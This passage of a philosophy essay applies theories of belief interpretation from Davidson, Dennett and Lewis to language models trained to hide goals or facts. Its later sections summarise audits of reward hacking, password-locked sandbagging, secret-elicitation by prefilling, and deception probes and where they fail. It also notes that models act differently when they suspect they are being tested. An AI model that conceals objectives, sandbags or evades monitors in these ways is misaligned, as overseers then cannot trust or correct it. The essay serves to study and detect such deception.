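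The reply also leaves the two men's hesitations unexplained. Viktor hesitates because he is choosing his words, while his sincere counterpart hesitates in the same places because he speaks slowly. If there is no fact about what either man believes, it is hard to see how these explanations could be true. This is particularly awkward for Davidson, who held that beliefs and desires cause actions. If they do, it should matter which beliefs caused Viktor's hesitation.

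A defender could avoid this difficulty by treating talk of belief as only a useful way of describing behavior. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, report that Dennett once sketched an emerging consensus among interpretationists that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. But this view would apply to everyone's beliefs, including Ines's ordinary belief that it is going to rain, not only to those of perfect pretenders.

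Dennett usually makes a stronger claim for belief. In *Real Patterns*, he quotes a passage which says that he takes the intentional stance to reveal a pattern in a person's actions that is "genuinely there." He also allows that two such patterns may exist side by side. He could therefore say that Viktor's conduct really fits both the pattern of a supporter and that of a concealer. But the same is true of his sincere counterpart's conduct, so this doesn't capture the difference between them.

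Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, keeps the idea that a belief is a pattern someone can identify, but he includes in the pattern dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. On this view, Viktor's sleepless nights are part of the pattern and make him a critic of the purges, so an interpreter needs to know about more than Viktor's behavior.

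## Interpretation from all the physical facts: Lewis and Byrne

Viktor's sleepless nights involve his brain, so an interpreter who knew every physical fact about him would not have to rely on his behavior. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined such an interpreter trying to understand a man named Karl. At the start she doesn't know what Karl believes, wants or means, but she knows how his body moves, what light and sound reach it, the mass and charge of every particle in it, its whole history, and how one physical event in it depends on another. From these facts she has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and what his sentences mean. She might learn that Karl accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" before she learns that it means that snow is white.

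Nobody could carry out this task. Lewis imagined the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize his question, which was how physical facts settle what someone believes. He assumed that they do settle it, so two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in their beliefs. But two people who behave alike can still differ physically, so this view leaves room for them to believe different things.

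### Six constraints

Lewis thought that common sense connects the physical facts to the mental ones. Everyone knows roughly how beliefs and desires depend on what people perceive, how they affect one another, and how they lead to action. A correct interpretation of Karl has to conform, more or less, to six principles drawn from this shared knowledge:

1. Charity: Karl believes and wants what we think he ought to, allowing for the life he has led. If his evidence was misleading, he makes the mistakes we would have made.
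2. Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for moving his body as he does.
3. Truthfulness: Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless there is a lion, thinks that others want the same, and believes there is a lion when he hears it.
4. Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
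5. Manifestation: Karl's beliefs, as he would express them, normally show in what he is disposed to say.
6. Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis hoped to state the second principle in terms of decision theory. What Karl's body does at any moment should have the highest expected utility of all the things it could do then. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to Karl, weighted by how likely he thinks they are. Suppose that speaking out against the purges is worth 10 to Boris, that being arrested is worth −100, and that he thinks speaking out carries a 90 percent risk of arrest. Speaking out then has an expected utility of 10 + (0.9 × −100) = −80. If applauding is worth −5 to him because of the shame, he should applaud. Pavel, who approves of the purges, should applaud too. We therefore can't use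 the Rationalization Principle to tell which opinion a man who applauds holds.

Charity doesn't settle the matter either. In Lewis's more careful version, the same way of reasoning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his, and the same basic values should explain both our desires and his. Like Davidson's charity, this favors calling Viktor a critic of the purges. But it also counts against saying he has an overriding wish to seem loyal, because few people with our basic values would have one.

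### What "normally" allows

Under Lewis's Manifestation Principle, we should be able to read Karl's beliefs off what he is disposed to say unless he has "some special reason for deception or secrecy." But whether he has such a reason depends on his beliefs and desires, which we are trying to find. This would be a vicious circle for a behaviorist who wanted to define each belief separately in terms of behavior, but Lewis needs only a set of beliefs, desires and meanings that fits the principles as a whole.

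He described how one could get there in rounds, using a method based on Davidson's. Suppose the interpreter first uses charity to guess that Boris thinks his neighbors innocent and wants to stay out of prison. She then sets aside the occasions when such a man would have reason to lie, including every meeting, and considers what he would say on the others. In Paris he would condemn the purges, which fits her guess. If his answer had not fit, she would have revised her account of his beliefs and desires, then checked whether she had set aside the right occasions.

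Lewis himself was inclined to favor a different order, in which the interpreter first finds the beliefs and desires that best explain everything Karl does, treating his speech as just more behavior, and then works out what his words mean. This makes the Manifestation Principle redundant. Lies need no special exception, since a lie is something else Karl does because of what he believes and wants.

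Viktor has a reason for secrecy whenever the purges might come up. If the interpreter sets all those occasions aside, Viktor's praise for the purges no longer counts against his being a critic, but nothing he would say counts in favor of it. The other principles don't help, even though the interpreter knows about every particle in Viktor's body. The six principles use the evidence that has reached him, his movements, and what he is disposed to say, but none mentions his brain. He may be just like some sincere supporter in all the respects they use.

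Lewis ended the paper by saying that if anyone proved that two seriously different interpretations could both satisfy all the known constraints perfectly, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Viktor looks like a good candidate for such a proof, so Lewis would have concluded that the list was incomplete.

### Mad pain and a defective calculator

Lewis found a use for facts about the brain when he took up a different problem, in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, explains that the paper describes a madman whose pain has neither the usual causes nor the usual effects. A functionalist, for whom pain is whatever has those causes and effects, can't say that he is in pain. Lewis also describes a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but consists of the inflation of cavities in his feet. Someone who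 identifies pain with a particular state of the human nervous system can't say that the Martian is in pain. Lewis wanted to allow for both, so he combined the two theories:

A state is pain for a population if and only if, with few exceptions, it has the usual causes and effects of pain when members of that population are in it. Someone is in pain if and only if they are in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.

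The madman belongs to the human population, so he is in pain whenever he is in the state that makes the rest of us wince, although it doesn't make him wince. Lewis also held that being pain is the same thing as feeling painful, so the madman can't have the state without the feeling.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, applied the idea to belief. He compared a person to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. In a defective calculator the state may do something else, but we would still say that the number is in register 17. Similarly, Karl might be in the state that, in people generally, is the belief that one is a fool. He would then have that belief even if the best interpretation of Karl alone did not include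 it.

An interpreter of a whole kind needs what Lewis called a scheme, a rule for working out someone's beliefs and desires from their total physical state at a given moment. The right scheme satisfies the constraints best overall, across all members of the kind, at all times, and in various circumstances they never actually met. A scheme can therefore use facts about the brain as well as behavior. Suppose Viktor's compatriots are generally in a certain brain state when they think their neighbors are innocent. This state arises from the right evidence, and people in it say "they did nothing" to anyone they trust. Viktor is in that state and his sincere counterpart is not. A scheme that made Viktor a supporter would have to assign the wrong beliefs to most of his compatriots or treat the same state differently in him alone. On the best scheme, Viktor is therefore a critic and his counterpart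 is a supporter, although the two would behave alike in any circumstances.

This assumes that the same belief involves the same sort of brain state in different people, and nobody has found such states. Lewis allowed that people might differ so much inside that Karl's kind contained only Karl and the various ways he might have been. Viktor's kind would then include a Viktor who cared less about seeming loyal and condemned the purges while in the same brain state. The scheme would probably still interpret him correctly, but with much less evidence.

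### One super-spartan and a world of them

This theory can account for a single super-spartan among ordinary people. When he burns his hand, he goes into the state that makes other people groan, so he is in pain even if his voice stays pleasant. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis defined a mental state as the one that typically has certain causes and effects. Because "typically" does not mean "always," he thought his theory avoided the counterexamples that had caused trouble for behaviorists.

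In the X-world, however, nobody winces. Lewis accepted that a state may entirely fail to play its usual role in exceptional cases, but insisted that such cases can't be too common. He could try comparing the X-worlders with us, but his own criteria for the appropriate population make this difficult. As Alward reports them, the population should preferably be human, include the individual in question, be one in which that individual is unexceptional, and be a natural kind, such as a species. Alward takes Lewis to choose the population that meets the most criteria. For an X-worlder, humanity meets only the first and last, while his own people meet all but the first. His own people are therefore the appropriate population, and no state of theirs makes them wince.

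The X-worlders may still be in pain, because wincing is only one of pain's effects. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, says that pain also leads people to judge that they are in pain and enables them to recognize it when it comes again. The X-worlders' pain does both. It also makes them long for relief and, together with their sense of honor, makes them keep their faces still. Going by common sense, we would expect the same of anyone who cared that much about not showing pain. So unlike the madman's pain, theirs works much as ours does, and it is their desires that are unusual. Lewis can therefore say that they are in pain without appealing to a population of people who wince, as long as he counts pain's effects on other mental states.

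The Weather Watchers are harder, because none of their states has any effect on behavior. The Rationalization Principle becomes trivial when applied to Wendy, since she can only stay where she is, and so staying has the highest expected utility whatever she believes and wants. Charity implies that she ought to expect rain when the clouds gather, but it would imply the same about a camera on a post if we were willing to treat it as a believer. As with Dennett's lectern, the difference between Wendy and the camera is inside her, where the gathering clouds lead her to expect wet ground and to be surprised if they pass over.

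That is a large part, though not all, of what the belief that it is going to rain does in us. Lewis said that a state can deserve a name without fitting the definition perfectly, and that there may be no exact answer to how close the fit must be. By that standard, Wendy probably believes that rain is coming. It is less clear whether she has desires, because so much of what desires normally do is make us seek or avoid things.

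### Borrowing a normal majority

A defender of the population theory might try to restore a normal majority by including the X-worlders' ancestors. Putnam's super-spartans had to train themselves to suppress their pain, so people before them presumably groaned. Suppose ten billion people did, and each generation since has added a billion who keep quiet. By the eleventh silent generation, most of the population has never groaned. If pain has to have its usual effects in most members, everyone's pain would stop being pain at about that time, though nothing had changed in anyone's body. One could give the earlier generations more weight, but the only reason to do so would be that one already thinks the later ones are in pain.

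Lewis recognized that this kind of objection has force. He asked why Karl's present pain should depend on "what causes what in the case of someone else," and he described his theory as a compromise. It had to allow for exceptional people, so it couldn't make mental states depend only on the person who has them. This is a fair reason to accept a little dependence on others when the exceptions are few. But the X-worlders' pain already has most of its usual effects inside them, so their case gives us no reason to accept any.

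We can't appeal to Wendy's ancestors if her kind never moved. We could group her with a similar species that does move, but the story doesn't say that her brain resembles any such species' brain. A wider population can also give the wrong answer. Alward points out that humanity may belong to some larger natural group in which the state that makes us wince has the effects it has in the madman. If we chose that group, we would have to say that he isn't in pain. To prevent this, we would have to give more weight to whether a population is human than to whether the individual is unexceptional in it. But we should compare a robot with robots of the same design, and that would require giving more weight to whether the individual is unexceptional.

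*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more general difficulty. It argues that because one person hardly affects the statistics of a large population, for almost any consistent set of attitudes we might ascribe to Karl, there is likely to be a scheme that gives him those attitudes and fits the population as well as any other. If so, Lewis's theory no longer makes Viktor a critic, since a scheme that made an exception for him would do just as well. The right reply seems to be that such a scheme is needlessly complicated. Lewis did say that mental features must have some underlying simplicity, or we could not keep track of them in one another as we do. But this reply adds simplicity as a further constraint on how we read people's brains, whereas in 1974 Lewis required it only of the rules for what their words mean.

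### Byrne's ideal interpreter

Lewis could do without his all-knowing interpreter. In the theory that Byrne calls interpretivism, she is essential. Interpretivists hold that reflection alone is enough to establish the following:

x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

Byrne compares this to the view that a state of affairs is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would be disposed to judge it good. On both views, the best possible human judge would not miss any of the relevant facts. Byrne finds this claim in Davidson and Dennett and rejects it. He also says that Lewis is "certainly not an interpretivist," because Lewis asked what settles the facts about belief, not how anyone could discover them. But Lewis does hold the broader interpretationist view that people have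 the beliefs that the best interpretation of them assigns to them.

Byrne doesn't give the ideal interpreter every physical fact, but he is willing to tell her any inner facts that matter. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a computer on Mars makes a human body with no brain move exactly as a typical person would. If the computer's control of the body would make us deny that it has beliefs, Byrne would let the interpreter know about that control.

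An interpreter who is allowed to look inside people can find beliefs they hide. The walker who glimpsed a rabbit was thinking about Quine's book *Word and Object*, and Byrne suggests that he might decide that Quine is seriously mistaken but be too embarrassed ever to show it. Suppose the interpreter already knows which of the walker's inner states go with the opinions he expresses about other philosophers. She finds a similar state that arose when he noticed a gap in one of Quine's arguments. This state leads him to silently reject a conclusion that depends on the argument, and embarrassment stops him whenever he is about to say so. The interpreter can explain all this if she takes him to think Quine is mistaken, but not if she takes him to admire Quine.

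But Byrne doubts that she is guaranteed to succeed. Even if she knew that a light bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up in the walker's brain, we could not be sure by reflection alone that she could tell what he believed. Defining the belief as the lighting of the bulb would provide a guarantee, but then the theory would not need an interpreter. Byrne also imagines a believer whose beliefs give off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby, and another who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching him, and whose senses are so sharp that he would notice if anyone were. The second would lose his belief as soon as an interpreter arrived.

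These are strong objections to the claim that some possible observer would always interpret a believer correctly. They don't apply to Lewis's theory, because it doesn't require anyone to observe Karl. The confusing rays are one more physical fact about Karl, and they don't change which interpretation of him is best.

William Child defends a related view in *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind* (1994). He argues that we can understand what belief is by looking at how people ascribe beliefs to one another, and that this is compatible with beliefs causing what people do. Byrne remarks that Child's interpretationist appears in "a bewildering variety of guises" and never quite becomes an interpretivist in Byrne's sense. Combining interpretation with causation is useful in Viktor's case, because if a good interpretation has to get the causes of behavior right, it can't explain his hesitations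 in the same way as those of his sincere counterpart, who is merely slow.

### Is this still interpretationism?

Two interpretations of Viktor fit all the behavior he would ever produce equally well, and a state of his brain determines which is correct. A representationalist could have said from the start that Viktor is a critic because he has an inner representation of his neighbors' innocence and uses it as a belief, or, as representationalists often put it, has it in his "belief box." If the inner state settles whether he is a critic, it is not obvious what interpretation adds.

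Much of what Lewis says strengthens this suspicion. In *Reduction of Mind* he calls himself a realist about the mind and identifies mental states with states of the nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among those who think we represent the world in something like maps. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls Lewis's account of how thoughts come to be about things the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows. Internalists, roughly, look for the explanation inside the thinker.

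An interpretationist can reply that inner facts count only as part of the account that makes the best sense of the whole person. A state of Viktor's brain is about his neighbors' innocence only because that reading fits the evidence that produced it, the conclusions he draws from it, his distress at night and his careful choice of words. If the same state had arisen from evidence of their guilt and he had slept soundly, it would have had a different content on the best interpretation.

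This differs from the view of representationalists who think that a state gets its content in some other way. For Fred Dretske, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a creature represents that something is so if part of the creature has the function of entering a certain state only when it is so. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain magnets whose function is to point toward water that is low in oxygen. Dretske thinks that to have beliefs, a creature needs a connected system of such indicators, partly built up by learning and ready to guide behavior. Wendy has nothing ready to guide behavior, so she has no beliefs on Dretske's view, while Lewis's interpretationism can probably allow that she does. An interpretationist can therefore take account of what is inside the head without accepting every kind of representationalism.

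Interpretationists and representationalists differ less when the representationalist also says that a state's content depends on its role in a person's reasoning. Even then, they may disagree about Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. An interpretationist like Dennett can call Rudolfo a believer whether or not anything in him represents rain. Lewis would require Rudolfo to have some inner state with the right causes and effects, so Lewis's view is closer to representationalism than Dennett's is.

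The reply therefore saves interpretationism only if the interpreter has to make sense of more than behavior. The 1974 Rationalization Principle required good reasons only for Karl's bodily movements, and every movement Viktor makes is equally rational on both interpretations. His dread at night and his silent speeches favor one interpretation only if an interpretation has to explain them too. With that change the theory can handle all three thought experiments fairly well, but it no longer ties belief to behavior.

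The table shows whether the best interpretation would be right about each hidden state of mind, depending on which facts it has to fit.

| Thought experiment | Past behavior | Behavioral dispositions | All physical facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-spartans and X-worlders, who hide pain and, in the X-world, the belief that they have it | Right about super-spartans, who report their pain. Wrong about X-worlders, who have always acted as if they had none. | Right about an X-worlder whom something could persuade to confess. Wrong about one whose resolve nothing could break. | Right. Injury causes a state that makes the X-worlder long for relief and, given his sense of honor, keep his face still. |
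| Perfect pretenders, such as Boris and Viktor, who secretly oppose the purges | Wrong about both. They have done only what a sincere supporter might do. | Right about Boris, who would speak out in Paris. Wrong about Viktor or his sincere counterpart, who would act alike everywhere. | Right about both, if the interpretation has to explain Viktor's thoughts and feelings and can't make an arbitrary exception for him. |
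| Weather Watchers, such as Wendy, who expects rain and wants snow | Wrong. Wendy has never done anything, so there is nothing to interpret. | Wrong, if Strawson is right that we may not ask what she would do if something made her an agent. | Probably right about her belief, which has its usual causes and many of its usual inner effects. Doubtful about her desire, which never leads her to seek or avoid anything. |

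## Language models trained to hide something

Nobody could know every physical fact about a person, as Lewis's interpreter does, but researchers can come close with a language model, a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Each prediction results from a long series of calculations arranged in layers, and anyone with a copy of the model can record every number in them. Researchers can also train a model to act on a fact or goal that it denies when asked, and then challenge others to identify it. Unlike a verdict on Viktor, the answers can be checked, because the researchers planted the fact or goal themselves. Calling it a secret does not settle whether the model believes anything.

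### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to get high marks from a grading system without doing what the marks are supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. That is encouraging, but one model with one objective can't show how often such audits succeed, and nobody can repeat the audit with people who have learned the answer.

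Results were much worse in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In sandbagging, a model hides an ability by doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the question came with a password. The other three did their best but had odd habits, such as using many double negatives, which the team had added to make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying out prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It wrongly identified all three of the other models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. In a second round, it had another 80 hours and could train the models further. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly below the average for random guessing.

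After further training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that hadn't been sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Brain-injured patients present the same difficulty, since a cure that let them express a belief might also have given them that belief.

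Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, a fairly generous standard.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many different passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models and hindered the agent with others. One model was skeptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that sorted the model's internal activity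 into recognizable themes. Another tool altered internal activity to push models toward honesty. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent with this tool, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

How the researchers had trained a model affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Average success was 51.3 percent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest, although the hidden behaviors were the same. A high success rate may therefore depend more on how a behavior was trained into the model than on the method used to find it.

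### Getting a model to finish the sentence

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide facts instead of goals. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold," but never said it. Another followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. A third answered questions as if it knew that the user was a woman, or in other versions a man, but said it had no such information. A smaller model, told what kind of secret to look for, then tried to guess it.

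The most successful method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is," and let the model complete it. A related method had the model write the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had suggested that this might work because training attaches secrecy specifically to the role of assistant. With these methods the guesser was right more than 90 percent of the time about the coded instructions and the user's sex. If the suggestion is correct, these models resemble Anna, who stops pretending in her own kitchen, because their secrets show in what they write outside the assistant role.

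The secret word was much harder to extract. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and the researchers had more success when they also asked for it in another language.

Reading the models' internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so there may be nothing to find while it refuses. Similarly, a person who always answers "no comment" needn't think about the matter each time. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect a concealed belief at the moment of denial.

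### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model. At a given layer and a given word, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers record h for many statements they have labeled honest or deceptive and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest ways to do this. It takes the average list for each group and subtracts one from the other:

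w = (average h for deceptive statements) − (average h for honest statements)

To score a new statement, the researchers multiply each number in its h by the corresponding number in w and add up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the statement as deceptive.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for deceptive statements and (1, 1) for honest ones. Then w is (2, 0). A new statement with activity (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The point halfway between the two averages scores 4, so if the researchers put the threshold there, the probe classifies the statement as deceptive. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for both groups. More elaborate probes choose w in other ways or combine activity from many words and layers.

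As with Putnam's V-waves, researchers calibrate a probe on cases where they know the answer before applying it to cases where they don't. But a probe gives a single score, not a stream of sentences, so it is more like the brain spikes that Putnam thought were too simple a test.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive statement a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Another common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive statements and the share of honest statements that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing also gives 0.5 on this measure.

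### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction, and if the deceptive examples come from role-play, it may detect role-play. Taylor and colleagues found that the habits added to their innocent models, including the double negatives, made probes raise false alarms. Critics therefore object that a successful probe may be tracking something that only correlated with truth or falsehood in its training examples, rather than what the model believes.

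*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe trained to find the true answer can fail when a model gives false ones. When a model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are always the same, so a probe can succeed by tracking either one. The two differ when it starts giving false answers. At the model's final layer, probes trained only on truthful contexts then had an AUROC near zero, whereas guessing would have produced 0.5. They ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, as one would expect of probes that track the answer the model is about to give.

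Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts, however, had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that had learned to deceive because deception was rewarded and that answered falsely in every trial of the relevant kind. The information was therefore still in the model, although someone who saw only the earlier result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it even from itself.

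Mixed training removes this confusion, but only because someone had thought of it. As with Putnam's X-worlders, investigators can't be certain they have thought of every relevant difference, here between honest and deceptive examples. They could also find it hard to tell "true" apart from "widely accepted" or "what the user will believe."

Even a probe that tracks the truth shows only that the information is present in the model's internal activity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a representation as an inner component whose function is to carry information about something and so to drive appropriate behavior. The nerve code in Dennett's locust would not qualify, because the animal apparently doesn't use it. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by altering the relevant activity and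 checking whether the model's answers change accordingly.

### Testing a lie detector requires a liar

When a probe fails to detect a model's apparent lies, the model may not be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. In either case, a probe that detected no lie would be right, but the test would count its result as a mistake. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model that was meant to know its user was a woman assumed in 23 percent of cases that the user was a man.

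Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denied it. The researchers also checked whether the models used the hidden information in unfamiliar tasks. In French, "I went to the bakery" is written with *allée* if the speaker is a woman and *allé* if the speaker is a man. When asked to translate such a sentence for the user, the model wrote *allée*. On such tasks, the models trained to know the user's sex acted on it 60 percent of the time when built on one underlying model and 78 percent when built on a newer one.

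Probes did badly on the 13 models. Two kinds of probe had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81 when researchers instructed the underlying models to lie, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Another AI system that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had removed responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the secret, which gave it an unfair advantage. Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in an influential 2025 probe study, which had reported catching at least 96 percent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Correcting the mistake lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent.

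They also acknowledge that their method is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which is already a kind of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in some way. Such a test would never include a perfect pretender like Viktor, because nobody could establish from what he says or writes that he was pretending.

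### The same denial, once false and once true

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with probes. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them conversations in which an earlier passage shows whether a later statement is false. Their more complex probes also combined activity from many words and layers. They tested these on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which Cooney and colleagues had made. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", supplied the answer "Yes" or "No," and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

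The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, a little over 0.8 for the two that concealed the user's sex, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. Once the researchers had removed the written reasoning, the text of the denials didn't distinguish the models, but the probe detected 94 percent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the true ones. Unlike Viktor and his sincere counterpart, these two models sometimes act differently, because only one of them pursues the goal when it has the chance.

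These results don't simply overturn the earlier ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out many doubtful cases by keeping only the lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that the reader had not flagged. A much simpler test also did as well as their most complex probe. After asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?", they compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes." The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this test and 0.908 for the probe. So in these models, what the probe detected internally was also present as a stronger or weaker tendency to confess. A dispositionalist could reasonably count that tendency as a disposition to behave, even if the model nearly always says "Yes."

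Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, it responded to questions about computer hardware by steering the user toward a fictional company, and it denied doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94 percent of its denials to business customers but flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when it talks with free users. They give a similar explanation for the model that did badly at mathematics, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of its hidden behavior.

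Both explanations are plausible, and the researchers checked the one for the mathematics model with a different tool for reading internal activity. But if we treat every lie that a probe misses as evidence that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe.

### What rewarding true answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding a model for true answers to many questions can't guarantee that it will answer other questions honestly. Developers therefore can't be sure that training a model to be honest will remove the need for detection.

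They count an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the system's best guess. Suppose the question is about some fact Y. The answer y is honest if and only if, for every other possible answer z,

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z | what the system observes),

where the probabilities come from the system's own picture of the world. An evaluator, who may be a person, rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess about Y. The theorem has two main conditions:

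1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the situations used for training, but does make mistakes in some other situation.
2. The training method is indifferent between all systems that earn the highest possible reward in the training situations.

According to the theorem, training under these conditions may produce a system that says what the evaluator would think is true, rather than an honest system.

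Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and judges every piece in the training set rightly. "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call this code correct?" then have the same answer throughout training, so a system that answers the second question earns the same reward as one that answers the first. Their answers differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. In this respect the second system is more like Boris than Viktor, because some circumstances would reveal which question it is answering, but they don't arise during training.

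The proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one of them, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make honesty easier to define, but a real system might not meet them. The condition of indifference matters most. A training method that favored honest systems for some other reason, perhaps because honest answers were easier to learn, would not satisfy it. The theorem also shows only that training *may* produce the wrong system, not how likely this is. The outlook is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. A second theorem shows that, in almost all environments of a certain simple kind, every system capable enough to earn the highest reward in any situation will then imitate the evaluator.

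Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might use tools for reading a model's internal activity to decide what to reward. The objections to probes would then apply to the training too, because a model rewarded for satisfying a probe might learn to do so without being honest.

### Secrets that nobody planted

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is a less reliable guide to what they do elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues note that the most advanced models can behave differently during evaluations. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

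The experiments show that a concealed fact or goal can leave traces, sometimes in what a model writes in an unusual setting and sometimes in its internal activity during an ordinary denial. It is much less clear whether investigators could find a secret that had formed without anyone intending it, because in most of these experiments they knew there was a secret to find, and Cywiński and colleagues told the guesser what kind of secret it was.

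Training a model to keep a secret can also make the secret easier to detect. In an early version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material connected with the secret. This biased the models' internal activity toward the secret, and tools for reading that activity were unrealistically successful at finding the secret word. The tools did less well after the researchers added a large amount of unrelated conversation to the training data. A secret that emerged gradually over long and varied training might be spread more thinly through the model and might not be tied to the role of assistant.

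Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, though Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train them to do so. These falsehoods are the closest thing in these studies to a secret that nobody planted for a test. On 90 questions about such subjects, all the researchers' probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. This is good evidence that probes can detect unplanted falsehoods. But the researchers already knew which questions to ask and what the true answers were, and they counted only answers that a judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

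Secrets that nobody planted could also be easier to find in some cases. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that had worked out for itself why it should do badly on a test might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which the models they trained to sandbag did not do. But at the end of the game, their team learned which models it had wrongly accused and which sandbaggers it had missed. Auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model have no such way to check whether it was hiding something.

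## Whether a deceptive AI is one of the three cases

An auditor who suspects a language model of hiding something usually assumes it believes one thing and says another. Putnam and Strawson could stipulate what the beings in their stories believed, but nobody can stipulate what a real machine believes. Before comparing a deceptive AI system with an X-worlder, a perfect pretender or a Weather Watcher, we therefore need some reason to think the system believes anything.

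### The case for machine belief

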